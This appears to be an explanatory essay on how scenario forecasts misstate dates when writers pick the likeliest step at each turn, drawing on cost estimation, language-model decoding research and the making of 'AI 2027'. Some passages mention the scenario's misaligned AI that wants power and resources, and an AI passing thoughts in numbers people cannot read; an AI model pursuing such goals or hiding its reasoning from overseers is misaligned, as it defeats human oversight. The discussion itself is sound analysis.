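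The shortcut fails when the model adds lognormal inputs. For the five independent steps above, a run with median inputs gives 30 months, but the median total is about 38. The shortcut can also overestimate. With three parallel tasks that each have a median of 6 months, a run with median inputs gives 6 months whether the milestone needs all three tasks or any one of them. The true median is 11.6 months if it needs all three and 3.1 months if it needs any one.

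The shortcut can even give a date when there is no median date. Suppose a milestone depends on two independent conditions, each with a 60% chance of ever being met. Each will probably be met, so the run with median inputs includes both and produces an arrival date. But the chance that both are met is only 36%, so the milestone will probably never arrive.

A model of AI progress typically contains sums, products and feedback in which better AI speeds up research, so it is hard to tell without a simulation whether the shortcut gives a date that is too early or too late. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduces the model that the AI Futures Project built after *AI 2027*. It reports that the older model "with median parameters" predicted "medians" of 2027 to 2028 for a superhuman coder, while the newer one predicted 2032. A reader could easily take the earlier dates for the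 middle of a set of simulated futures. A single run with median parameters is still useful for comparing two models or seeing the effect of changing one input, as long as both results come from the same method. The newer model can also represent uncertainty by running Monte Carlo simulations with different parameter settings.

### What project and cost estimators found

Cost estimators noticed the problem with adding modes long before anyone applied it to AI. According to Book, two French authors, Giguet and Morlat, described it in 1952 in an article on systematic errors in the estimated cost of public works. But until well into the 1990s, estimators of space systems and other advanced technology usually added up the most likely costs of the parts, and often presented the total as the most likely cost of the whole programme. The chance of delivering the programme for that sum was typically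 between 20% and 30%.

This is much higher than the 1% chance for the five independent lognormal steps, and close to the 21% chance for steps that all lengthen together. Strong links between the parts of a programme could explain the difference, but so could less skewed costs, and the range alone isn't enough to tell which.

GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods* works through an example for 32 unmanned aircraft, whose costs fall into seven categories. The most likely costs of the seven categories add up to $2.47 billion. In GAO's Monte Carlo simulation, the median total was $2.61 billion, and the chance of spending $2.47 billion or less was about 15%. A manager who wanted an 80% chance of staying within budget would need $2.79 billion.

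Software accounts for nearly 90% of the difference between the sum of the modes and the mean total, if each cost has a triangular distribution that peaks at its most likely value, as is usual in this kind of simulation. The most likely software cost is $35.5 million per aircraft, but the range runs from $32.3 million to $52.5 million. A forecaster with limited time should therefore examine the steps that could run very late more closely than those with narrow or nearly symmetric ranges.

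Software developers make the same mistake with working hours. Jørgensen, in *Fallacies and biases when adding effort estimates*, considered ten similar tasks that would each most likely take 15 hours, could hardly take less than 10, and would take 20 on average. The most likely efforts add up to 150 hours, but there is a 99% chance of needing more. Jørgensen put the most likely total at about 200 hours. (The tasks have gamma distributions with a scale of 5 hours, shifted by a minimum of 10, so the exact gap is 9 × 5, or 45 hours, and the most likely total is 195.)

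Jørgensen also examined how 44 small and medium-sized software companies in Europe and Asia prepared their estimates. Thirty-two of them added up a single figure for each task, which they either left unexplained or described as something like "most likely effort". Six gave a range for each task, but only two of them calculated means before adding. Three companies added a contingency to the total. Jørgensen considered this a poor remedy because someone who doesn't know the difference between the most likely and the mean effort can't know how much to add.

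To see how much the error might matter, Jørgensen used records of 42 software projects and 440 smaller programming tasks. In both sets, the work most often took about as long as estimated. But on average the projects took 42% longer and the smaller tasks 16% longer, so a company that added up these estimates should expect overruns of that size even if every estimate of the most likely effort was correct. For the smaller tasks, the mode and the median were the same, so adding medians would have been no better. Jørgensen used the records that were available, so the percentages may not apply to other companies. They also describe working hours, which add up even when people work in parallel.

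PERT can correct for skew only if planners supply skewed ranges. Five of the companies typically gave ranges that were symmetrical around the most likely effort, such as 20% below to 20% above. With a range like that, the PERT formula returns the most likely effort. People's ranges are also usually too narrow. In an earlier study that Jørgensen cites, software professionals gave ranges that they were supposed to be 90% sure, or almost sure, would include the actual effort, but only about 30% did.

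Jørgensen therefore suggests that estimators choose each task's distribution from a few ready-made ones, based on how far off earlier estimates of similar work were, instead of inventing a minimum and maximum. They would then add either the means or, by simulation, the whole distributions. Software companies may have hundreds of finished tasks to learn from, but someone forecasting the first arrival of a new technology has far fewer comparable cases and has to guess both how long each step will take and how skewed its distribution is.

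## Does choosing the likeliest event at every turn give the likeliest story?

Most scenarios contain turning points as well as steps of uncertain length. Suppose a research project depends on one funder, and there is a 60% chance that the funding continues. If it does, the milestone arrives in year 2, 3 or 4, with chances of 34%, 33% and 33%. Otherwise the team must look for money elsewhere, and the milestone arrives in year 6 (90%) or year 8 (10%). Multiplying the chances along each path gives the probability of each of the five possible stories.

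| Story | Chance | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|
| Funding continues, arrival in year 2 | 20.4% | 20.4% |
| Funding continues, arrival in year 3 | 19.8% | 40.2% |
| Funding continues, arrival in year 4 | 19.8% | 60% |
| Funding stops, arrival in year 6 | 36% | 96% |
| Funding stops, arrival in year 8 | 4% | 100% |

A writer who uses the stepwise most-likely method chooses continued funding, because 60% is more than 40%, and then year 2, because 34% is more than 33%. That story has a 20% chance. The most likely whole story, at 36%, is that the funding stops and the milestone arrives in year 6. No other story ends in year 6, so year 6 is also the modal year. The median is year 4. The stepwise date, year 2, therefore matches neither the mode nor the median of the writer's own distribution.

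The mistake happens at the first step, because the 60% is the combined chance of three stories and the writer can tell only one of them. To find the most likely story, the writer has to look ahead to the most likely ending on each side and compare 60% × 34% with 40% × 90%.

A small change in the probabilities can also shift the stepwise date by years. If the writer moves one percentage point from year 2 to year 4 in the case where funding continues, the stepwise date changes from year 2 to year 4, while the modal year and the median don't change.

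The stepwise story is the most likely one if its overall chance is above 50%, because all the other stories together then have less than 50%. It is also the most likely if the turning points are independent, since a product is largest when each of its factors is largest. Few scenarios meet either condition, because a detailed story rarely has a chance that high and a writer normally chooses each event based on what has already happened.

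### The likeliest story can be unlike almost all the others

Even the most likely whole story may give readers the wrong impression. Suppose there are twenty possible surprises over the next few years, each independent and with a 10% chance of happening. The most likely list of surprises is the empty one, with a chance of 0.9^20, or about 12%. Each list with exactly one surprise has a chance of about 1.35%, and each list with two has about 0.15%, but there are so many non-empty lists that the chance of at least one surprise is about 88%.

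| Surprises | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of possible lists | 1 | 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,047,225 |
| Chance of each list | 12.2% | 1.35% | 0.15% | 0.017% | under 0.002% |
| Chance of this many surprises | 12% | 27% | 29% | 19% | 13% |

The most likely number of surprises is two. Because the surprises are independent, the stepwise method correctly finds the most likely story, but that story contains no surprises, even though the writer thinks there is an 88% chance of at least one.

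In the October 2025 discussion of how *AI 2027* was holding up, a commenter gave a more extreme example. If each pixel in an image independently has a 51% chance of being black and a 49% chance of being white, the most likely image is completely black, yet nearly all of the probability belongs to images that are about 49% white. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of how language models produce text, gives a similar example with 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most likely sequence is 100 heads, but it is only about seven times as likely as any particular sequence with 51 heads and 49 tails, and there are about 10²⁹ of those.

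The commenter added that correlations between neighbouring pixels don't remove the problem, which is true of weak correlations but not of very strong ones. If all twenty surprises had a single cause and always happened together, the empty list would have a 90% chance of being right. Real surprises are probably somewhere in between, since a war, for example, makes several other upheavals more likely.

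The commenter's remedy came from statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that deals with very large numbers of particles. Physicists work with quantities that summarize a whole box of particles, and have no use for the most likely arrangement of all the particles in it. The commenter suggested that a forecaster likewise first choose a summary quantity that matters, such as the number of major breakthroughs by a given date, and then take its mode. In the example of the twenty surprises, the mode is two, so the writer can pick two surprises to put in the story. The chance that exactly those two happen is only 0.15%, but the story contains a realistic amount of surprise.

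Choosing the mode works well for one quantity at a time, but the modes of several quantities may not fit into one story. In the funding example, the funding most likely continues and the most likely arrival date is year 6, but the two never occur in the same story.

### Grouping the options

Choosing a summary quantity groups stories together, since all 190 lists with two surprises go into one group. The most likely option always depends on some such grouping, even when the writer hasn't thought about it. Suppose that, if the original funding stops, any one of four new funders is equally likely to rescue the project, and the writer counts each rescue as a separate story. The 36% for year 6 is then split into four stories with 9% each, and the most likely whole story becomes the one in which funding continues and the milestone arrives in year 2. The modal year is still year 6, because the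 writer's opinions about dates haven't changed.

Adding detail to a story makes it less likely, so comparing a detailed story with a vague one is unfair. Even among equally detailed stories, the writer has to decide which details count as differences.

Eli Lifland raised this problem in the same discussion, writing that the mode is not well defined for most of the choices in *AI 2027*. The options are not numbers, so which one is most likely depends on how one divides them into categories. Lifland's example was the goals that advanced AI systems will have. If a writer divides the possible goals very finely, the most likely single option is that the AI is very well aligned, meaning that it wants what it is supposed to want. But the team thought some form of misalignment was more likely overall, so they chose misalignment first and then one of the most likely misaligned goals.

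Choosing the likeliest event at each step can produce different stories depending on how the writer divides the possibilities. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the AI is aligned and a 10% chance of each of eight misaligned goals. A writer who picks the likeliest of all nine possibilities will write about an aligned AI. A writer who first asks whether the AI is aligned will choose misalignment, which has an 80% chance, and then pick a goal that is half as likely as alignment. Both writers agree on every probability, but one story may end well and the other in disaster.

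*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) shows how hard it is to find a natural grouping of possibilities. It sorts the goals an AI might have into six hypotheses. One is that the AI follows its developers' written specification, and another is that it does what the developers intended even where the specification differs. Most people would call both good news, so someone who picked only the largest of the six could underrate the chance of a good outcome. The last category is "other", which Kokotajlo thought contained the vast majority of possible goals, though for most of them it is hard to tell a plausible story of how an AI would come to have them. This makes it hard to write a scenario about "other", however likely it is.

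The scenario had to give its AI a specific goal. The team chose an AI that wants things like power, knowledge and resources for their own sake, although these are normally means to something else. Lifland told AXRP that the team had given this perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. He explained that they tried to depict what they thought most likely on the high-level questions, then had to fill in details they knew were unlikely. This order seems sensible, because whether the AI is aligned matters much more to readers than which of eight misaligned goals it has. But it is a judgement about what matters, and readers can't infer it from the finished story.

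The team treated inventions in a similar way. A stepwise writer could leave out every specific improvement in AI methods, just as they could leave out Lifland's upheaval, which has a 3% chance each month. According to Lifland, the team instead assumed that some improvements would probably come before AI could fully automate coding, and then picked the ones that seemed most likely, even if each had less than a 50% chance of coming so soon. This is much like deciding that there will be two surprises and then choosing which two. One of the improvements they picked lets an AI pass its thoughts to its future self as long lists of numbers that people can't read, instead of as text.

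### What random draws give

A writer who draws each step at random, according to its probability given the earlier steps, doesn't have to work out which story is likeliest, because each story appears with exactly its own probability. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* calls this method ancestral sampling and notes that it is mathematically equivalent to drawing whole texts from the full set. The method doesn't require a list of all the stories, and it works however strongly the steps depend on one another.

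One draw gives only one date, but many draws recover the whole distribution, as they did for the thousand writers who each drew a year from a table. In the funding example, the middle date of just a hundred drawn stories will be year 4 about nineteen times out of twenty. Splitting the rescue among four funders doesn't change this, because the four rescue stories together still come up 36% of the time. Drawn stories also include the right number of surprises on average. In the example with twenty possible surprises, the stories average two each, and only 12% have none.

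On a single step, the most likely option is more likely to be right than one drawn at random. Over a whole story, the random draw can do better. In the funding example, a randomly drawn story has a 25% chance of matching what actually happens, compared with 20% for the stepwise story and 36% for the most likely one. The random draw beats the stepwise story because it sometimes takes the less likely turn that leads to the most likely ending.

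The weakness of a single draw is that it may be strange. About 4% of the stories drawn from the twenty surprises contain five or more of them, and a reader who sees only one of those stories can't tell that it is unusual. Lifland told AXRP that the team perhaps should have sampled more "crazy things", but that each one would have given critics something to attack, since that exact event would probably be very unlikely.

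### Greedy choice and exact search in language models

Scenario writers rarely give a probability for every step, so it is hard to measure how far their stories are from the most likely ones. A language model, however, gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and researchers can compare the texts that result from different ways of using these probabilities.

Greedy decoding applies the stepwise most-likely method to tokens. Beam search keeps several partial texts, extends each with every possible next token, and keeps the most probable results. A beam of two would be enough for the funding example, because the writer would keep both funding outcomes after the first step and then see that year 6 has the highest total. In a longer text, beam search can still drop the beginning of the most probable text before its advantage shows.

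Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, measured how often greedy decoding and beam search miss a machine translation model's most probable translation. They devised a search that is certain to find it. Each extra token can only lower a text's probability, so the search can abandon any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far. On 2,169 sentences translated from English into German, greedy decoding missed the most probable translation for 73.6% of the sentences. A beam of ten missed it for 57.7%, and a beam of a hundred, with ten times the computation, still missed it for 53.6%.

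The most probable translations were terrible. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable output was empty. On BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation matches a human one, greedy decoding scored 29.3 and the beam of ten scored 30.3, while the exact search scored 2.1. When Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out very short outputs, many of the most probable translations were still far too short. They blamed the model's bias towards short texts, and concluded that machine translation needed "just the right amount" of search errors to work.

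Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, thought that much of the blame belonged to searching for the most probable text. They drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence from models for English paired with German, Nepali and Sinhala. On text like the models' training data, the empty translation appeared at least once for between 7% and 29% of the sentences, depending on the languages. For those sentences, it appeared only 1.2 times per thousand draws on average. So even where the empty translation is the most probable one, its probability is tiny. Probability was spread so thinly across translations that they called the most probable one "essentially arbitrary".

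The random draws gave a much better picture of the distribution the models had learned. Their lengths and word patterns were reasonably close to those of human translations, whereas beam search usually produced shorter translations and strayed further from normal usage. But a single random draw was on average a worse translation than the result of beam search, scoring 22.4 against 28.6 on METEOR, a measure of translation quality, on ordinary test texts.

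In a third method, Eikema and Aziz drew thirty translations and kept the one most similar, on average, to the others. This scored 28.8, about the same as beam search. An empty translation would do badly by this rule because it resembles none of the others. The same rule can be used for dates. If similarity is measured by closeness in years, the date closest on average to all the others is the median, which is year 4 in the funding example.

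The two papers give different explanations, but both can be true. A better model would give empty translations even less probability, but its most probable text could still be unlike most of the others. The second problem matters more for forecasting because it would remain even if every probability were correct.

The problem also occurred outside translation. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) describes exact searches with a story-writing model and with general language models of 7 billion parameters, and examines the degenerate texts that these searches found to be most probable. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees with Eikema and Aziz that one should judge a model by its whole distribution, but looks for causes of bad results other than the low probability of the most likely text. This is reasonable, because any particular good translation of a long sentence also has a low probability.

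### Sharpening each step or the whole text

Sharpening a distribution is a compromise between drawing from it at random and always taking the most probable option. It means raising each probability to a power α greater than 1 and rescaling the results to add up to 100%, so that likely options gain probability and unlikely ones lose it. Language models commonly do this one token at a time, which is called low-temperature sampling. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed sharpening the probabilities of whole texts instead, and proved that the two methods are different.

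Step-by-step and whole-text sharpening do the same two operations in a different order. Step-by-step sharpening adds up the probabilities of all the texts that begin with a given token, then raises the total to the power α. Whole-text sharpening raises each text's probability to the power α before adding them up, so it favours a token that leads to one very likely text over one that leads to many unlikely texts. In the funding example with an α of 4, step-by-step sharpening weights continued funding at 0.6⁴ and a stop in funding at 0.4⁴, which strongly favours continued funding. Whole-text sharpening weights continued funding at 0.204⁴ + 0.198⁴ + 0.198⁴, or about 0.005, and a stop at 0.36⁴ + 0.04⁴, or about 0.017, which favours the stories in which funding stops.

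| | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 8 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chances | 20% | 20% | 20% | 36% | 4% | Year 4 |
| Each step sharpened | 30% | 27% | 27% | 16% | under 0.1% | Year 3 |
| Whole stories sharpened | 8% | 7% | 7% | 78% | under 0.1% | Year 6 |

As α grows, step-by-step sharpening approaches the stepwise story, while whole-story sharpening approaches the most likely one. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives another small example with two tokens and an α of 2. Texts that begin with a certain token have a total probability of 21% under whole-text sharpening and 31% under step-by-step sharpening.

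Nobody can list all the texts a model might write, so Karan and Du approximated the sharpened distribution. Their program writes part of an answer, goes back to a random point, rewrites everything after it, and then keeps or rejects the new version, favouring more probable text. It repeats this many times as the answer grows. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model got 49.6% right with plain random draws, 69.0% with step-by-step sharpening and 74.8% with the new method. A version of the model trained further with rewards for correct answers got 78.5%. The new method needed almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary writing. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) later introduced an approximation more than ten times faster.

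An α of 4 gave the best results, and Karan and Du noted that choosing the single most probable text is not necessarily best for reasoning. But it is doubtful that such programs actually draw from the sharpened distribution. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that with realistic amounts of computing, the programs mostly search for high-probability text. With one model, a much simpler procedure that writes sixteen answers in parallel and regularly keeps only the four most probable got 70.0% on MATH500, compared with 70.6% for a more elaborate whole-text sampler.

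Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the sharpened distribution much more closely. For one model already trained to follow instructions, this raised the MATH500 score to 78.4%, from 75.4% with step-by-step sharpening. But a model without that earlier training ended up giving answers that were far too short, much as the most probable translations had been in 2019. The approximate programs avoided this problem because they never matched the sharpened distribution closely enough.

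Harder problems reduced the benefit further. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that whole-text sharpening gained two to four percentage points over ordinary random draws on MATH-500, but had no consistent gain on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. With one model, sharpening got 9.6% on the 2024 AIME problems and greedy decoding got 16.7%, while on the 2025 problems the two were about equal. Each year has only thirty problems and the greedy result came from a single run, so the exact gap means little. The share of AIME answers that never reached a conclusion also rose, from 12.2% with ordinary draws to 22.4% with sharpening.

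These experiments reward a single correct answer, and a model's more probable answers are often its better ones. But sharpening of either kind hinders a forecaster who wants to know the spread of possible dates. In the funding example, it moves the median from year 4 to year 3 or year 6, and drawing more stories won't correct this. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) similarly warns that when people combine many outputs from one model, too little variety can lead to a stable but incorrect consensus.

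## Does the step-by-step method err early or late?

Critics of the method behind *AI 2027* mostly thought, like Max Harms, that it would give too early a date. But Eli Lifland gave an example of the opposite error. If the writers had gone month by month and always chosen the most likely outcome, a particular breakthrough in AI methods might have come very late or not at all. Both can be right because they have different steps in mind. A writer can estimate how long each milestone will take, or decide what happens in each month.

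Suppose a milestone has a constant hazard of 5% a month. A writer who picks the most likely waiting time will choose month 1, as with any constant hazard. A writer who goes through the calendar asking whether the milestone arrives each month will answer no for month 1, because there is a 95% chance that it doesn't, and no for every later month for the same reason. The two writers agree on every probability, but the first forecasts the earliest possible date and the second forecasts that the milestone never arrives. The median is month 14 and the mean is 20 months.

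If three such milestones have to happen one after another, the first writer puts the third in month 3. Its most likely months are 40 and 41, which tie, and its median is month 54. Adding up the most likely lengths of right-skewed steps usually gives a date that is too early, as it does here. In the second writer's scenario, the first milestone still has not happened.

### Stepping through the calendar

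Each month's "no" has a 95% chance of being right if all the earlier ones were, but the chance that five years of them are all right is less than 5%. If the writer instead asked at the start whether the milestone would probably have arrived by the end of each month, the answer would change to yes in month 14, which is the median.

A calendar writer includes the milestone only when it is more likely than not to arrive within the next step, so the result depends on how long the steps are. With yearly steps and the same 5% monthly hazard, the milestone still never arrives in the scenario, because its chance of arriving in any given year is only 46%. With two-year steps, the chance is 71%, so the milestone arrives in the first step. The deciding length is 14 months, the shortest step in whole months for which the chance exceeds 50%.

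A constant hazard is an extreme case. Suppose instead that the hazard is 1% in the first month and rises by one percentage point a month. The mode is then month 10, the median is month 12 and the mean is just over 12 months. A writer who goes month by month puts the milestone in month 51, the first month in which "yes" is more likely than "no". By the writer's own probabilities, the chance that the milestone still hasn't arrived after 50 months is about one in 6.5 million.

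| Length of each step | Stepwise answer, constant hazard of 5% a month | Stepwise answer, hazard rising from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Never | Month 51 |
| 3 months | Never | Months 22 to 24 |
| 6 months | Never | Months 13 to 18 |
| 1 year | Never | Months 1 to 12 |
| 2 years | Months 1 to 24 | Months 1 to 24 |

The birthday problem has the same structure. Guests enter a room one at a time until two of them share a birthday. A match is more likely than not by the 23rd guest, and the 20th guest is the most likely to complete the first one. But someone who asks whether each new guest matches anybody already there will keep answering no until the 184th, because that is when the earlier guests' birthdays first cover more than half the year.

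Greedy decoding can fail in the same way. A language model ends a text by producing an end marker, and greedy decoding stops only if that marker is the most likely next token. In *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved that greedy decoding can continue forever even when the model assigns zero probability to endless texts. In their proof's model, the end marker is always the least likely token, but its probability never falls below a fixed positive minimum. Greedy decoding therefore never produces the marker, although random sampling eventually would, as with a constant hazard.

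They also tested how often this happens with trained models by having them continue the beginnings of sentences from Wikipedia. They stopped each text at 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training example. Random draws always ended before that. Greedy decoding failed to end for about 12% of the beginnings with one type of model and between 1% and 2% with another. Keeping two candidate texts at each step instead of one reduced the 12% to 1.4%. With GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, 38% of the greedy texts had not ended after 500 tokens.

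One remedy Welleck and colleagues proposed was a model in which the probability of the end marker rises with every token. This made greedy texts end, though the model became somewhat worse at predicting text. A forecaster can't similarly raise the hazard just to make the story end, because the hazard is the forecaster's opinion about the world.

### When the question is not yes or no

Scenario writers who work through the calendar in order usually ask a more open question. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo began *What 2026 looks like* with a history of 2022, then wrote a history of 2023 that assumed the first had come true, and so on. The story is full of events, and the AI Futures Project credits it with predicting limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Kokotajlo later said that it had overestimated AI-powered persuasion and underestimated AI's contribution to economic growth,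 so its errors went in both directions.

A writer who asks how much progress each year brings avoids answering "not yet" every year, but can still predict an arrival date that is far too late. Suppose a project needs 12 points of progress, and each year independently brings 1 point (50%), 2 points (25%) or 4 points (25%). One point is always the most likely result, so the step-by-step scenario takes 12 years. That is the longest the project could take, and the chance of it is about 1 in 2,000. The modal year and the median are both year 6.

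Here the amount of progress each year has a long right tail, and its most likely value is below the average. A scenario that uses that value every year therefore includes too little progress and puts the arrival date too late. In the milestone method, the waiting time has the long right tail, so the most likely wait for each milestone is shorter than the average wait, and using it puts the date too early.

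Calendar steps can also give a date that is too early. If most years bring steady progress and a few bring a disaster, the most likely year brings more progress than the average year, so a scenario made only of most likely years will reach the milestone too soon. This is the situation Harms had in mind. Lifland's upheaval has a 3% chance of happening each month, which gives it a 60% chance of happening at least once in 30 months. Leaving it out makes the date too early if the upheaval would delay the milestone, and too late if it would bring the milestone closer.

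For AI, it is unclear which kind of omission matters more. If existing trends are enough to reach the milestone, the omitted events are mostly obstacles, and the story will tend to reach it too early. If the milestone requires inventions that don't exist yet, a strict monthly writer will omit those too, and the story may never reach it.

### Deciding first that something will happen

The *AI 2027* team fixed this by first deciding that some inventions would arrive and then picking which ones. To see why this works, suppose there are ten possible improvements in AI methods, and each independently has a 1% chance of arriving in any month until it does. In the first month, there is a 90% chance that none arrives. Even over two years, any given improvement will probably not arrive (a 79% chance). But there is a 91% chance that at least one of the ten arrives in that time, and the most likely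 number is two.

A writer who strictly follows the monthly method would ask 240 questions, one for each improvement in each month, and answer no to all of them. To fix this, the writer can instead ask how many of the improvements will happen, answer "about two", and pick two, as in the example of the twenty surprises.

The repair requires the writer to decide what belongs in the group and how long a period to consider, neither of which can be worked out from the steps themselves. If the list had thirty improvements instead of ten, each with the same 1% chance, the most likely number in two years would be six. Nobody has a complete list of inventions that don't exist yet, so the number in the story partly depends on how many the writer could imagine. The writer could instead estimate the total from the past rate of such improvements, but would then have to assume that the rate will stay the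 same or say how it will change.

The writer must also decide when in the period the event happens. Suppose the writer has decided that the single milestone with a 5% hazard will arrive within two years. The most likely month is still month 1. But if the writer then asks month by month whether it has arrived, "not yet" remains the likelier answer until month 23, when only two months are left. The repair therefore guarantees that the event happens, but monthly steps will still place it near the end of the period.

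According to Lifland, the two improvements the team chose ended up right before the superhuman coder. One lets an AI pass on its thoughts as lists of numbers, and the other is a memory shared between copies of the AI. This effect could explain their position. But they could also come right before the superhuman coder because they finally made it possible, so the timing alone doesn't show that anything went wrong.

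### Fixing the end date first

A writer can also choose the end date first and then fill in the steps, in which case the steps are not evidence for the date. Kokotajlo remarked in *What 2026 looks like* that most stories are written backwards from an ending the author already has in mind.

Suppose a writer decides that the third of the three milestones above will arrive in month 24, and places the others in months 8 and 16. If the third milestone does arrive in month 24, those are the average dates for the first two, so the path is a reasonable picture of how it might happen. But the writer thinks each milestone takes 20 months on average, with only a 12% chance of reaching all three by month 24. A reader who adds up the three eight-month steps may take the total as confirmation of the 24-month date, but the writer started with that date.

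A scenario can mix the methods. The AI Futures Project wrote the events of *AI 2027* one period at a time until the story reached an ending, then scrapped it and did the same again, without aiming for any particular outcome. The year, however, came from Kokotajlo's median when the writing began.

A writer can still learn something about a date by filling in a path to it, if convincing paths are harder to find for some dates than for others. Suppose a writer gives an early date a 50% chance of being realistic. If it is realistic, the writer has a 90% chance of finding a convincing path to it. If it isn't, the chance is still 80%, because a skilled writer can make most things sound convincing. Finding a path then raises the 50% only to 53%, while failing to find one lowers it to 33%. A finished scenario is weak evidence for its date because readers would probably have seen an equally convincing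 one for a different date.

The *AI 2027* team had a failure of this kind, though with an outcome rather than a date. Lifland told AXRP that they tried for a while to write a good ending that didn't depend on making AI safe during a slowdown of only two or three months. They struggled to find one that seemed realistic, because a longer slowdown required political assumptions that were hard to believe. Lifland thought this was useful to know.

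But a failed attempt may only mean that the writer hasn't yet found the right path. In 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040. The team spent most of a year on it and thinks the plan is plausible enough to aim for. They present it as a recommendation, not a prediction, so the detailed steps are meant to show that such a delay could work and give no reason to expect superintelligence in 2040.

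## What did the year in "AI 2027" stand for?

Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2027 when he and Eli Lifland began drafting *AI 2027* in January 2024. By publication in April 2025, his median had moved to 2028. The team kept 2027, so the year in the published scenario was his mode, not his median.

### From median to mode

Kokotajlo had held a median of 2027 since joining OpenAI in late 2022. Lifland explained the reasoning on the AXRP podcast. In 2024, Kokotajlo thought AI systems were already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that developers had done little to train them for those. He thought a few more orders of magnitude of such training might be enough. He also knew of no benchmark on which AI would still have room to improve after 2027 if current trends continued.

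Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of an argument from Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic. They estimated when AI would master the existing benchmarks and added time for the gaps between benchmarks and real work.

By then the draft was nearly finished. The team considered moving the events back by about a year, but decided this would take a lot of time and wouldn't change the implications. Instead, they explained in the scenario's first footnote that their medians were somewhat later and that the story was closer to their mode. Kokotajlo also told the journalist Kevin Roose about the difference, and later admitted he hadn't expected people to make "such a big deal" of it.

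The AI Futures Project has since published a history of both authors' medians for AGI, which it defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (drafting begins) | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
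| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The earlier figures fit the definition only loosely. In late 2023, for example, Kokotajlo forecast when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. The 2028 figure at publication was for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself.

When drafting began, Lifland's median was eleven years later than the year in the story. Lifland later explained that the scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view rather than an average, because giving one person the final say seemed better than having a committee design it. The other authors were happy to help because they thought 2027 was plausible and close enough to their own modes.

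The year 2027 could have been the mode of both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts. If both were roughly lognormal, starting in April 2025, Kokotajlo's forecast, with a median in the middle of 2028, would peak during 2027 for any σ between about 0.4 and 0.8. The chance of AGI by the end of 2027 would then be between 34% and 42%. Lifland's forecast, with a median in the middle of 2031, would need a larger but still reasonable σ of about 0.9 to 1.1 to peak in the same year, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 would be about 20%. Kokotajlo would therefore have thought AGI by that date about twice as likely as Lifland did.

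### Several milestones in one year

The scenario places several milestones in 2027. AI begins the year able to do most of a research engineer's job and ends it better than humans at everything. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, summarized the plot in *Introducing AI 2027* as AI passing the human level in mid-2027 and reaching superintelligence by early 2028.

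The "AI 2027" team has given 2027 as the mode for different milestones at different times. In October 2025, Lifland said it was the most likely year for a superhuman coder. A month later, the team added a note to the scenario saying that 2027 was the most likely year for AGI. In 2026, Lifland told AXRP that it was close to the most likely year for the whole takeoff that follows the automation of human work.

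In the story these events are only months apart, so the choice hardly matters, but it can matter more in a forecast. At publication, Lifland's median was 2030 for a superhuman coder and 2031 for AGI, but Lifland thought the two waits were strongly correlated. If AI can fully automate coding within a year, that suggests automation needs relatively little computing power and few new methods, and the next steps will probably need less too. This could explain why the most likely year was about the same for several milestones even though the medians were further apart.

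"AI 2027" also says that AI's rise from research engineer to superhuman over the course of 2027 "represents roughly our median guess", but that it could be up to five times slower or faster. The authors seem to have meant the speed of the change, not its date. Even a careful reader who had missed the footnote could easily conclude that 2027 was their median year.

### How the authors say they wrote it

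The authors agree that they wrote the story one period at a time, but they describe their choice of events differently.

Kokotajlo told the journalist Jasmine Sun, in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025), that the team wrote the end of 2024, then 2025, then 2026. When they reached the wildest parts of 2027, they paused to play war games, in which people act out the decisions of governments and companies, and then continued writing with ideas from the games. The AI Futures Project reports that it ran about 25 of these games and got feedback from more than 100 people.

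In one game, the players had their AI systems build reliable lie detectors. This made it much easier for the US and China to check each other's compliance with a treaty. The US president also used the detectors to test people's loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo said that the team hadn't been thinking about lie detectors until then. A writer working alone and always choosing the most likely next event would probably not have thought of them either.

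The team considered using one of the games as the scenario. This would have been closer to drawing a story at random, because nobody chooses the course of a game in advance. They instead wrote their own story and took only ideas from the games.

Kokotajlo gave a simpler account in August 2026 on a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. He said the scenario was the team's "best guess at each moment" of the most likely continuation. Taken literally, this describes the stepwise most-likely method. But the phrase may not be exact, because he was explaining to a general audience that the team had made a forecast, not just invented an interesting story.

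That description seems accurate for some events. The team asked people who work on policy in Washington about the 2028 presidential election, and none of them knew what would happen, so the team picked its best guess, Vice President Vance.

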